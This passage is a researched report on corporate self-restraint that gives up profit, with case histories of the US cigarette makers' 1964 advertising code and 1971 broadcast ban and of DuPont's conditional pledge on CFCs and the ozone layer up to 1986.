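# Companies that held back against profit, and how their restraint ended

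## What corporate self-restraint is and how its ending can be judged

Corporate self-restraint is a company's decision to give up lawful, profitable business on grounds of safety, health or conscience. For example, a shop might stop selling a product, a manufacturer might close a line, or a software company might turn down a contract. Well-documented cases run from the advertising code that US cigarette makers adopted in 1964 to the pauses in model training at AI companies in 2026. These cases raise the question of whether such restraint lasts.

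How the ending should be judged depends partly on the kind of restraint. In *unilateral restraint*, one company gives up lawful, profitable conduct without waiting for rivals or for a legal duty. This depends on one company's management, so a new chief executive or a bad year can end it. An *industry code* is a set of rules that competing companies adopt together and police themselves. While all members comply, none loses ground to another, but each can gain by cheating, and companies outside the code are not bound by it. A *conditional pledge* is a promise to stop if a stated event occurs, such as proof of harm. A company gives up little when it makes the pledge. It has to stop only once the event occurs, and by then it may dispute that the event has happened, or may have rewritten the condition. People often confuse these kinds and credit a company with restraint when it has only made an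 untested pledge, one whose condition never came up.

This report is mainly concerned with responsible conduct that reduces profit, though much responsible conduct pays for itself. Elhauge (2005), in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, gives the example of a timber company that could lawfully clear-cut its land. Its managers decline, and they admit that future goodwill will never make up for the profit they are giving up. The example raises the question of whether managers may do this with other people's capital.

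### What courts allow and what markets allow

US law usually lets companies give up profit because of the business judgment rule, under which courts do not review the merits of directors' decisions unless a shareholder can point to something like fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. In 1968 an Illinois appeals court applied the rule to the Chicago Cubs, the only major league baseball club that played no night games at home. A minority shareholder had sued to make the club install lights. Philip Wrigley, its president and the owner of about 80 percent of its stock, had refused because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and feared that night games would harm the neighbourhood. The court rejected the suit, reasoning that a decaying neighbourhood might hurt the club in the long run and that it was not the court's job to decide whether Wrigley was right. Elhauge argues that similar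 reasoning protects most restraint, since managers can almost always plausibly claim that it serves long-run profit and courts have no reliable way to test the claim. *Making Sense of the Business Roundtable's Reversal on Corporate Purpose* (Bainbridge, 2020) instead holds that the law requires directors to put shareholders first and maximize their profits. The two readings differ less in practice than they seem to, because a duty that courts rarely enforce stops few managers. Any sacrifice of profit still has to be "reasonable", for which Elhauge suggests a ceiling of about 10 percent of profits, and courts are much stricter once a company is up for sale.

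In Elhauge's account, the limits that matter are normally "set not by law but by the market constraints": customers, lenders, shareholder votes, managers' own stock options and the threat of a takeover. Bainbridge agrees at least that the incentives of directors and managers still favour shareholders. The takeover threat arises because the timber company's share price reflects the profits it makes while leaving its trees standing, so a bidder who intends to cut them can offer more. Even if most shareholders would rather keep the forest, each may sell anyway, because one small holding will not decide the forest's fate and selling secures the premium promptly.

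Competing companies face a collective action problem, since each would accept restraint if all did but loses by going first. A *binding rule*, meaning a law, treaty or enforceable order that applies to rivals as well, removes the penalty for going first. An industry code is meant to do the same without the state, but an agreement among competitors to hold back may violate antitrust law, a difficulty that a company acting alone does not have. In 2019 the US Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into four carmakers that had made a voluntary agreement with California's air regulator. It closed the case without charges the next year.

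### Three endings

A restraint has *survived alone* if the company still keeps it while its rivals remain free not to. It has been *reversed* if the company has resumed the conduct it had given up, or has reworded its promise to allow it. It has been *overtaken* if a binding rule now requires everyone to do roughly what the company had been doing by choice.

Each of these verdicts applies only as of a given date, because a restraint that has survived for ten years may still end, and a legislature can repeal a law that has overtaken a restraint. Reversal also comes in degrees, since companies often narrow a promise before they drop it. An industry code survives alone if members still obey it although no law requires them to, and it counts as reversed even if its text stays in force but nobody enforces it.

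Once a rule requires the same restraint of a company's rivals, the company has not failed, but the case stops providing evidence of its own resolve. Nobody can say how long it would have held out against rivals who were free to take its customers.

### Displacement

Whether a restraint lasts and whether it does any good are separate questions. A company can keep its word for decades while its rivals supply what it no longer sells, so total harm falls by less than the drop in the company's own sales would suggest. Economists call this displacement or, in energy markets, leakage.

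Suppose companies in a market sell 100 harmful units a year, and one of them sells 40. If that company exits and rivals replace three quarters of its sales, the rivals sell 30 more units and the market total falls to 90. The company can truthfully report that it cut its own harmful sales by 40, but total harm has fallen by only 10 units. A rule capping the whole market at 60 units would achieve the full reduction of 40, because it would also bind the rivals.

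The three quarters comes out of ordinary supply and demand. When the 40 units disappear, the product becomes scarcer and its price rises. Say that each extra dollar on the price draws 3 more units out of rivals and puts buyers off 1 unit. The price must then rise by $10, at which point rivals supply 30 more, buyers want 10 fewer, and the gap of 40 has closed. In general, if rivals add *s* units per dollar and buyers drop *d*, the displaced share is

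*s* / (*s* + *d*)

which is 3/4 here. Displacement is therefore high where rivals can expand cheaply and buyers will pay almost anything. It reaches 100 percent only if buyers ignore the price altogether, or if rivals can supply any quantity without the price rising at all.

Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) applied this reasoning to oil in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*. By their central estimates, retiring a barrel of production cuts world emissions by 40 to 50 percent of that barrel's life-cycle emissions. The reduction depends partly on what replaces the barrel. A barrel from the Canadian oil sands accounts for about 650 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent. Withdrawing it saves roughly 350 kilograms if the substitute comes from the world's fields at random, and 280 if it comes from other oil sands. These are model results, because when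 a well closes in New Mexico, nobody can observe another producer pumping the extra half barrel in response. But they do count against the familiar excuse that if one company stops producing, others will replace all of its output.

That excuse fits much better when a company sells the business instead of closing it. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing?*, studied 888 sales of polluting industrial plants between 2000 and 2020. Companies under more environmental pressure were more likely to sell such plants. A rise of one standard deviation in the pressure index was associated with a 54 percent relative increase in the likelihood of a sale, compared with 9 to 31 percent for closing plants or cleaning them up. The buyers were more often privately held and less often covered by the agencies that rate companies on environmental and social conduct. Xu says in Moist's *The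 Pollution Shell Game* (2025) that the buyers were not necessarily better at running the plants, only under less scrutiny. Pollution changed no differently at plants that were sold than at plants that were not. Sellers might have kept the plants they could clean up, or buyers might have cut pollution elsewhere, so Duchin and colleagues also added up pollution from all the plants of both parties. The combined total did not fall. The sellers' environmental ratings rose by 160 percent on average.

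When a company withdraws from a business, it matters a great deal whether it closes the business or sells it. Closing an oil field takes capacity off the market, while selling a plant leaves all of its capacity there. Under the three endings alone, both companies count as having "survived".

### Restraint with an eye on the law

Companies often hold back with possible legislation in mind. *Pre-emption* is voluntary action meant to prevent or soften a law. *Raising rivals' costs* means supporting a rule because it burdens competitors more than oneself. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003), the economist Thomas Lyon associates pre-emption with whole industries acting together and raising rivals' costs with single companies seeking an advantage.

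Lyon's example of pre-emption is Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that the US chemical industry's trade association made a condition of membership after the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. One of its key aims was to forestall heavy government intervention. Restraint of this kind can be real. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, found that companies cut their toxic releases when the threat of regulation, measured by membership in conservation groups, grew. But if the restraint depends on the threat, it would probably weaken as the threat fades.

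Lyon illustrates the other motive with the aluminium maker Alcoa, which had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5 percent from their 1990 level and then spoke up for a mandatory climate law. Alcoa wanted the law to allocate emission permits in a way that gave credit for past cuts. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a dominant company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, provided the measure raises the market price by more than it raises the company's average cost. This can work without bankrupting rivals, and a mandatory product standard may achieve it at almost no cost to the company that asks for it. Kennard argues in *The Enemy of My Enemy* that climate rules shift market share toward the companies that can adapt most cheaply, which explains why some of them lobby for such rules. This doesn't make the rule a bad one, but it does make a company's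 enthusiasm for having its own restraint overtaken by a rule weak evidence of conscience.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether voluntary action by companies reduces demand for regulation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested voters, activists and government officials, and found that fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. Dana and Nadler (2019) found that when companies announce a change of practice, public support for a law requiring it can rise.

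The largest test of the public's reaction found an effect close to zero. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, showed real corporate campaigns to more than 2,800 Americans. Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste made no significant difference to support for a bottle-deposit law. Walmart's efforts on neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, raised support for regulating them by about 3 points out of 100. Participants who read about Walmart thought the problem was already being solved, which lowered their support, but they also expected less resistance from the company, which raised it. When Kim and colleagues repeated the whole-industry experiment of Malhotra and colleagues, the effect disappeared in the full sample. Pre-emption through public opinion therefore looks weak. It may still work on officials and activists, who were not included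 in the repeat and have more say over whether a bill advances.

### Limits of the evidence

Most of what is known about corporate restraint comes from famous cases, which are not a random sample. Newspapers report dramatic exits and embarrassing retreats, but a company leaves no record when it quietly declines a line of business or drops a promise few people had noticed. If six of ten well-known cases ended in reversal, that would not show that 60 percent of all restraints end that way. Case histories are more useful for showing how a restraint ended, including who took over the abandoned business, what the company said when it changed course, and whether a law came first.

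Motives are mixed in nearly all of these cases. The same exit can protect a company from lawsuits, please its staff, rid it of a low-margin product and reflect a sincere belief that the product is harmful. The companies that sold plants in Duchin and colleagues' study would have had reason to sell even without any concern for the environment, because a sale cut their yearly chance of an enforcement action by roughly 5 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 7 percent.

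*Forgone profit* is the amount a company would have earned without the restraint, net of the lawsuits, lost customers and regulation it avoided. It is always an estimate. Suppose a product earns $50 million a year, and dropping it saves the company $30 million in expected legal costs and keeps customers worth another $5 million. The forgone profit is $15 million. If the expected legal costs were $50 million instead, the company would gain $5 million by dropping the product. Accounts record the lost revenue but not the savings from avoided lawsuits. Managers have reason to exaggerate the sacrifice to the public and understate it to shareholders. A takeover bid from someone who plans to end the restraint is one of the few events that puts an outside price on it, and most restraints never attract such a bid.

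## The cigarette makers' advertising code and the broadcast ban, 1964 to 1971

On January 11, 1964, an advisory committee to the Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, reported that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men. It also associated smoking with a 70 percent increase in men's death rates at any given age. A week later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced plans to require a health warning on every cigarette pack and in every cigarette advertisement. *Actions of the Congress and the Federal Government on Smoking and Health* (Klebe, 1979) dates the final rule to June 23. The cigarette makers wrote their own advertising code between the announcement and the final rule.

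### The code of 1964

In April the nine major US cigarette makers announced the Cigarette Advertising Code. Advertisements could not address people under 21 or make positive health claims. Models could not be, or look, younger than 25. The code also banned athletes' testimonials and any suggestion that smoking was essential to social prominence, success or sexual attraction. The companies had already stopped advertising in college newspapers and handing out samples on campus. An administrator with no ties to the industry could veto any advertisement, and a company that ignored a veto faced a penalty of up to $100,000.

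TIME's report on the announcement called the code a clear attempt to forestall or soften the FTC's controls, which makes it a plain case of pre-emption. The magazine thought even the tattooed Marlboro men might have to disappear, but they stayed.

The companies gave up little under the code. They and their main rivals gave up the same few ways of advertising cigarettes, whereas CVS, the pharmacy chain, later stopped selling them altogether. The industry was spending some $200 million a year on advertising, an average of about $22 million per company, so the largest fine was less than half of one percent of an average company's yearly advertising budget.

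The companies chose Robert Meyner, a lawyer and former governor of New Jersey, as administrator. By then the scare over the Surgeon General's report was fading. Shipments had fallen sharply after the report, but TIME's *Tobacco: Tar Czar* reported that they rose from 29 billion cigarettes in February to 44 billion in April, almost 5 percent more than a year earlier.

Sherman (2021) writes in *Cigarette Ads Are Banned from Broadcast Media* that the companies meant the code to persuade Congress that they were ready to regulate themselves and that the FTC stood in the way. Congress gave them most of what they wanted. The FTC put off its rule at the request of a House committee, and the labelling law of July 1965 required a warning on packs but not in advertisements. It is hard to say how much of this the code achieved, since the industry also had allies in Congress from the tobacco-growing states.

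### How the companies enforced it

Sherman describes the code's limits as difficult to interpret and enforce, and mentions Meyner's power to impose fines but not any fine he imposed. *Decision and Aftermath* (Pontius, 1966), a master's thesis by a student with experience in the advertising business, examined cigarette advertising from 1950 through 1965 and concluded that the code had failed to change the advertising's main thrust.

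In 1966 the companies disagreed over whether to keep the code's ban on advertising tar and nicotine content, according to Calfee (1985), in *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970*. The FTC had opposed such figures for years, but that year it began encouraging companies to give smokers comparative numbers, as its staff later recounted in a National Cancer Institute volume. Publishing the numbers was likely to help a company with a low-tar brand and hurt one whose main brand was strong.

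The broadcasters had a separate code, which was supposed to limit the appeal of cigarette commercials to the young. Warren Braren, who had managed the New York office of the body that administered it, told a House committee in 1969 that television networks and advertising agencies regularly overruled his staff. Agencies submitted commercials only if they chose to, and some tobacco sponsors had never subscribed to the code. Braren testified that the broadcasters' association had misled Congress and the public into thinking self-regulation was meaningful.

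Richards, Tye and Fischer reviewed the history of the cigarette makers' code in *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* (1996) and found that companies had regularly violated its main provisions, in letter and in spirit. Soon after adopting the code, the industry "quietly dismantled" its enforcement system, and a revised version of 1990 left enforcement out entirely. Yet for 32 years the companies cited the code as evidence of their responsibility when they argued against local, state and federal regulation. On this evidence, the code counts as an early reversal.

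The Camel campaign of 1988 shows how little the code's text constrained advertisers. The code set a minimum age for models, but that did not rule out cartoons. R. J. Reynolds introduced Joe Camel, a cartoon character. Reason describes print advertisements and billboards that showed him shooting pool in a tuxedo and playing in a blues band.

Companies used codes in the same way abroad. *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* cites a 1995 internal letter about devising a voluntary marketing code for the region. The code was to spell out every marketing freedom the law had not yet removed and serve as "a demonstration of responsibility with Government".

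### The anti-smoking broadcasts

The code allowed the companies to keep advertising on television. A June 1967 ruling by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, changed their interest in doing so. Under the FCC's fairness doctrine, a station that aired one side of a controversial issue had to air the other. The lawyer John Banzhaf complained that cigarette commercials promoted one side of the dispute over smoking. The FCC agreed and ordered stations that carried the commercials to carry a significant amount of anti-smoking material too. Broadcasters and cigarette makers fought the ruling in *John F. Banzhaf, III v. Federal Communications Commission* (1968) and lost.

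From 1968 to 1970 stations gave anti-smoking messages airtime worth an estimated $50 million a year. Cigarette commercials brought broadcasters about $225 million a year, so there was roughly a dollar of free advertising against cigarettes for every $4.50 the companies spent on the air. The political scientist Gideon Doron reported in *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (1979) that consumption per person aged 14 and over fell by an average of 1.6 percent a year from 1964 through 1970, and by 2.6 percent a year in the last three of those years. Those averages imply a decline of about 0.85 percent a year in the four years before the free messages, so the rate roughly tripled once they were on the air. The timing is consistent with the messages having reduced smoking, though other things also changed in those years.

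Doron argues that cigarette commercials mostly move smokers from one brand to another, so if every company stopped running them, the brands would roughly keep their market shares and the companies would save money. Anti-smoking messages shrink the whole market. The companies would therefore gain if both kinds of advertising disappeared together.

No company could get this result alone. If Philip Morris had left television in 1968, its rivals' commercials would have kept drawing away its customers. The anti-smoking messages would also have continued, because stations had to air them as long as they carried any company's cigarette commercials. This was an unusual collective action problem because the companies stood to gain protection from health information by solving it.

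The weak point is the claim that commercials only shift smokers between brands. Doron relies for this on a Philip Morris executive, who had an interest in saying so. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior In The Cigarette Industry* (1999) supports the claim, finding that advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after 1971. But Mirza (2019), in *Advertising Restrictions and Market Concentration in the Cigarette Industry*, treats it as well documented that advertising encourages young people to try tobacco and discourages smokers from quitting. Yearly sales figures could easily fail to show an effect on teenagers that takes a decade to appear.

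### The offer of 1969 and the antitrust problem

The 1965 law protected cigarette advertising from federal rules only until July 1, 1969. That February, the FCC said it would propose banning cigarette commercials from the air if Congress let the protection expire. The House responded in June with a bill that favored the industry. It strengthened the warning on packs but barred the states permanently, and federal agencies for six more years, from regulating cigarette advertising. The bill provoked a backlash in the Senate and elsewhere. *The New York Times* announced that it would require a health warning in any cigarette advertisement it printed.

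In July the broadcasters proposed to phase out cigarette commercials over about three years from January 1970. Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, then told a Senate subcommittee on behalf of all nine manufacturers that they would stop advertising on television and radio on December 31 if the broadcasters cooperated, and otherwise by September 1970, when their contracts ran out. He asked Congress to protect the companies from antitrust law.

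The request had a practical basis, because competitors who jointly refuse to deal with a supplier risk a lawsuit for collusion. The broadcasters were about to lose $225 million a year because nine competitors had agreed to stop buying from them. A successful plaintiff collects three times its damages, so if a court had found even $100 million in lost profit, the companies would have owed $300 million. TIME's *Tobacco: The Dike Breaks* reported that the National Association of Broadcasters was determined to fight any exemption.

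Antitrust law had caused less trouble in 1964, when the companies discreetly sought the Justice Department's assurance before discussing the code. Apart from college newspapers, hardly anyone outside the industry lost money because of the code. Leaving television changed what the public saw far more, but it also exposed the companies to a lawsuit. Antitrust law can therefore most hinder the joint restraints with the largest effects, because those are the ones that cost other people money.

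Congress then made the restraint compulsory. President Nixon signed the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act on April 1, 1970, and it banned cigarette commercials on television and radio from January 2, 1971. The date accommodated particular televised events, according to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*. The companies no longer needed an agreement to stop advertising, so the broadcasters had no collusion to sue over. Six radio companies instead challenged the statute as a violation of free speech and lost, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

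Cigarette makers in West Germany made a similar calculation. *Inhaling Democracy*, a history of cigarette advertising there, cites a company memo on a 1969 meeting in Hamburg. According to the memo, German manufacturers were willing to give up television advertising if the pressure for legislation became too great.

### Whether the ban suited the industry

In 1968 the brokerage Smith, Barney and Company advised clients that cigarette makers had an incentive to stop their commercials voluntarily. It estimated that a ban in force that year would have raised earnings per share by about 25 percent at R. J. Reynolds and by more than 60 percent at two smaller companies, Liggett & Myers and P. Lorillard. If the estimate was even roughly right, the companies would have earned more by leaving television than by continuing to advertise on it.

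Doron reports that the industry spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970, and that its spending stayed well below its earlier average for the next five years. But Qi (2011), in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, used company data made public by tobacco lawsuits and found that spending fell sharply after the ban but passed its old level within five years. Qi had the better data, so the saving was probably temporary. The published version of the paper uses a model of competition among the companies to attribute 74 percent of the rebound to industry dynamics and 26 percent to learning.

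Much of the money went into print. Within a month of the ban, consumer magazines were carrying more than twice as many pages of cigarette advertising as a year earlier. Congress had foreseen some of this, and the Senate's bill, according to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, let the FTC act early against print advertising if the switch became a "gross abuse". Companies also got back on television by sponsoring motor races such as the Winston 500 and placing displays at the track where cameras would show them.

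Sales also rose. Americans smoked 554 billion cigarettes in 1972, 3 percent more than the year before, and Doron puts average growth in total sales at 2.5 percent a year over the five years after the ban. He compares this with the earlier decline of 2.6 percent a year, but that overstates the change, because the decline is per person while the growth is for the whole country, whose adult population was growing. If that population grew by 1.5 percent a year, for instance, smoking per person rose by only about 1 percent a year. Still, the steep decline in smoking per person had stopped.

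There is less agreement on why. Doron argues that the ban took the anti-smoking messages off the air along with the commercials. Banzhaf said the law's greatest effect so far was that these messages appeared far less often, because stations no longer had to run them for free. Twenty months into the ban, the FTC was urging the government to buy airtime to replace the lost messages. But a growing share of the population was also entering the ages of 25 to 44, when people smoked heavily, and the companies were promoting low-tar brands to worried smokers. *Cigarette Advertising and Public Policy* (Johnson, 1988) reports two statistical studies that found no significant fall in demand from the ban. These findings are evidence against its supporters' hope that it would reduce smoking, but they do not show that it increased smoking.

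The ban may have reduced smoking while raising the companies' profits. Tremblay and Tremblay, in *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*, argue that companies which cannot advertise compete less, so prices rise and people smoke less. Mirza's review of earlier work found mixed evidence that the 1971 ban reduced competition. In Mirza's own data, from 64 countries between 2001 and 2017, advertising bans were linked to more concentrated cigarette markets, but bans that left most media open, as the American one did, had little or no such effect. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986), however, found that American smokers stuck to their brands more after the ban, which would have made it harder for a new company to enter the market.

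Share prices might have settled the argument, since they reflect what investors expected the ban to do to profits. Mitchell and Mulherin studied the ban in *Finessing the Political System* (1988). Lamdin tested share prices again in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results* (1999) and got results that conflicted with those of an earlier study. The reaction is hard to measure partly because the news came out in stages, from the FCC's threat in February 1969 to Nixon's signature fourteen months later, and a study that measures the wrong week will miss it. Prices may also have moved before the threat, since anyone who had read the Smith, Barney report could have bought the shares in 1968.

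Doron concludes that the industry captured the regulation, and did so "designedly". The evidence that the companies benefited is stronger than the evidence that they planned the outcome. Only weeks before Cullman offered to take their commercials off the air, the House had passed a bill that would have protected those commercials from federal regulators for six years. The companies made the offer only after that bill had run into trouble in the Senate. This timing suggests that they preferred to be left alone and, when that became unlikely, chose the form of defeat that would hurt them least. The Senate committee's bill also barred states and local governments from regulating cigarettes, which was worth having in exchange for commercials they were likely to lose anyway.

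### Health claims and the tar derby

Doron complained that regulation had silenced the industry's critics. Calfee, an FTC economist criticising his own agency, argued that regulation had also stopped the companies from criticising each other.

He argues that frightening smokers hurts large companies more than small ones. Suppose an advertisement warns that cigarettes are dangerous and presents one brand as less so. Out of every 100 cigarette sales, it scares away 5, spread over all companies by market share, and wins the advertiser 1 from rivals. An advertiser with 10 percent of the market loses 0.5 and gains 1, so it comes out ahead, while one with 35 percent loses 1.75 and gains the same 1. The industry as a whole loses 5 in either case. Small companies are therefore tempted to run such advertisements, and large ones want them stopped.

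After *Reader's Digest* ran an article on the harm from cigarettes in January 1950, Viceroy, a filter brand, advertised that the magazine explained why filtered smoke was better for readers' health. Competitors responded with their own health claims, while a growing number of medical studies linked smoking to cancer. Pontius reports that by July 1953 cigarette consumption was 11 percent lower than a year earlier. The FTC then drew up advertising guides that ended nearly all health claims. From 1957 to 1960 it tolerated tar and nicotine figures in advertisements, and the average tar and nicotine content of the cigarettes sold fell by more than a third. In 1960 it arranged an industry-wide agreement to drop the figures, and the decline slowed.

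On this view, the 1964 code's rule against health claims was hardly a sacrifice, because it continued a truce that the FTC had arranged and that protected the largest companies from the smallest. *The industry effects of information and regulation in the cigarette market*, a study of share prices from 1950 to 1965 that Calfee co-wrote, fits this account. It found that the frightening advertisements of 1953 and 1954 lowered the companies' market values, which recovered once the FTC's guides had ended them. The Surgeon General's report of 1964 had no significant effect on market values.

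Calfee counts lower tar and nicotine as an improvement in cigarettes, which public-health researchers dispute. The National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001) concludes that advertising for filtered and low-tar cigarettes led people to see them as safer than regular ones. Doron had already noted that people who switched to mild cigarettes tended to smoke more of them to get the same nicotine. Cutting the tar in each cigarette by a third could therefore reduce a smoker's intake by much less than a third, and a smoker who felt reassured had less reason to quit. This is a serious objection to Calfee's claim that the tar derby improved health, but not to his explanation of why the largest companies were glad to see it end.

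## DuPont and the ozone layer, 1974 to 1996

In 1975 the US chemical company DuPont made a larger promise than the cigarette companies, whose code limited only how they advertised. DuPont said it would stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases it sold under the name Freon, if evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. It announced in 1988 that it would stop, but by then it also had commercial reasons to do so.

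### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs are cheap, do not burn and are barely toxic. By the 1970s manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, and to clean electronics. About half of all CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common kinds, went into spray cans, according to *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere* (Lubkin, 1975).

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that the stability of these gases made them dangerous. Nothing near the ground breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Chlorine then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

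Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again. Chemists at the time believed one atom could destroy about a thousand ozone molecules before it ended up in a less reactive compound. Rowland predicted that releases at the 1972 rate would eventually destroy 7 to 13 percent of the ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer.

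The gases rise slowly, so ozone would keep thinning for ten years or more after the last release, and some of the effect would last up to a century. A National Academy of Sciences panel warned in July 1975 that waiting to measure a loss directly would make it too late to prevent worse ones. This was a serious problem for any promise to stop once the harm was proven.

DuPont had more to lose than any other company. In the mid-1970s it had over half of US CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

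### The pledge and who judged it

DuPont said in an almost full-page advertisement in *The New York Times* on June 30, 1975, that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some of the gases "cause a health hazard through depletion of the ozone layer". It had first made this promise in 1974, according to *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism* (2019). In the advertisement, the company also said that there was no experimental evidence of depletion so far, and that nothing significant would happen to the ozone in the three years researchers needed to settle the question.

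DuPont did not say who would decide whether the evidence was reputable, so in practice DuPont decided. Several public bodies reached conclusions much sooner. In June 1975, the month of DuPont's advertisement, a federal task force called the gases a "legitimate cause for concern" and recommended restricting them unless new evidence removed the concern. The National Academy of Sciences published its main report in September 1976. In *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1976), Russell Train, head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), took the report as confirmation that CFCs deplete ozone and that the depletion would cause more skin cancer. On Train's reading, the evidence had met DuPont's condition fifteen months after the advertisement. DuPont welcomed the same report because the Academy had advised against immediate restrictions.

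The law also required less proof than DuPont wanted. In 1976 the CFC makers backed a bill that would have required the government to find "probable harm" before imposing restrictions. The Clean Air Act of 1977 instead let the EPA act if CFCs "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In 1979, when the Academy predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16.5 percent, DuPont replied that "no ozone depletion has ever been detected", according to *DuPont's Disgraceful Deeds* (Doyle, 1991), a critical history based on a Friends of the Earth report.

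Richard Ward, a DuPont researcher, told a cosmetics-industry audience in *The Future of Fluorocarbons* (1976) that ozone varies so much naturally that the small loss predicted so far would be hard to detect. A company that accepted only a measured loss as evidence would therefore have kept producing CFCs for years even if Molina and Rowland were entirely right.

Ward had a respectable argument for a short wait. He calculated that delaying a decision until 1978 would reduce the ozone by at most an extra 0.5 percent, in the mid-1980s, after which it would recover. American spray cans would account for a loss of about 0.1 percent, equivalent to the natural protection a person would lose by moving eight miles south. But his calculation covered a delay of about two years, and DuPont kept asking for more research for the next decade.

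### Johnson Wax

Johnson Wax, a family company that made household products, acted on the same evidence. On June 17, 1975, thirteen days before DuPont's advertisement, its head, Sam Johnson, announced that the company had removed CFC propellants from its production lines. Its scientists had told him only that the ozone hypothesis "may be possible".

SC Johnson's own account, *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, says the company left the aerosol business in several countries where it had no alternative propellant, and gave up a British antiperspirant business in which it led the market. It also says another chief executive stood up in a meeting and yelled that Johnson was going to "ruin" the whole industry. The change was slightly less immediate than the announcement implied. In September the company's New Zealand branch was still removing the gases and reformulating one last product, according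 to The Press' *Aerosol changes* (1975).

Johnson's restraint probably increased its profits in the end, though the company could hardly have counted on that in 1975. The replacement gases, propane and isobutane, were among the cheapest available, and the company says it saved millions of dollars. It also printed on its cans that they contained no gas "claimed to harm the ozone layer", which made competitors' cans look suspect.

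Comparing the two companies is a little unfair to DuPont, because it had plants that made CFCs, while Johnson Wax bought them and could buy something else. Still, Johnson Wax accepted a loss because CFCs might damage the ozone layer, without waiting for the proof DuPont required before it would do the same.

Worried customers were abandoning CFC sprays altogether, so rivals did not take the business that Johnson gave up. Other large consumer companies followed Johnson, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC sales at risk. World CFC use had been growing by about 10 percent a year, but Resources' *Aerosol Sprays* reports that it fell by about 15 percent from 1974 to 1975, and that the whole decrease was in the United States.

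### The aerosol ban and the end of research on substitutes

In March 1978 three federal agencies ordered an end to "non-essential" CFC sprays. Chemical companies had to stop making CFCs for most spray cans on October 15, though the agencies exempted some inhalers, aircraft maintenance products and a few other uses. Releases from spray cans had already fallen 41 percent, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

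Most European governments refused to follow, and Britain's ICI and France's Atochem went on selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that DuPont and the other US makers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the American ban. Most of that loss probably came from the shrinking of their home market rather than from foreign rivals taking their sales. American spray makers had switched to other propellants and to pumps, and CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so producers sold mainly to customers in their own region. World production stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983.

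The US makers now had more factories than they needed, and the price of CFCs, adjusted for inflation, did not rise for more than a decade. DuPont had learned that a rule binding only American companies could hurt it while its European rivals carried on. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend the limits beyond spray cans, DuPont helped found a lobbying group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, and argued that the United States could not solve the problem alone.

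Meanwhile DuPont had been looking for substitutes. In 1976 Ward described the search as a contingency plan and said there was not yet a good reason to stop using CFC-11 and CFC-12. The chemists wanted compounds that contained hydrogen, because natural reactions in the lower atmosphere break these down before much of their chlorine can reach the ozone. They had promising candidates by 1979, but none were as cheap as the gases already on sale.

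Accounts of how much DuPont spent on substitutes in the late 1970s differ widely. A Harvard Business School case study, quoted by Doyle, gives $3 million to $4 million a year, while Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives about $70 million for the second half of the decade. According to the Harvard study, DuPont spent "practically nothing" on substitutes from 1981 to 1985, because they cost more and because the company doubted that further regulation was coming. The Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that "the substitutes could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

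A reasonable manager at DuPont could have concluded in the early 1980s that the danger was receding. By Doyle's account, the Academy lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss to 5 to 9 percent in 1982, and Maxwell and Briscoe put the estimates of those years at 2 to 4 percent. But a company that seriously expected to honour a pledge of this kind had reason to keep working on replacements, since the proof might arrive in any year. DuPont let that research lie idle for about five years, and in 1986 it said it would need roughly five years to bring alternatives to market.

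### The change of position in 1986

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted losses so large or so fast, and scientists did not yet know whether CFCs were to blame. CFC production was growing again, because new demand from refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the demand lost from spray cans. DuPont expanded production in Japan that year.

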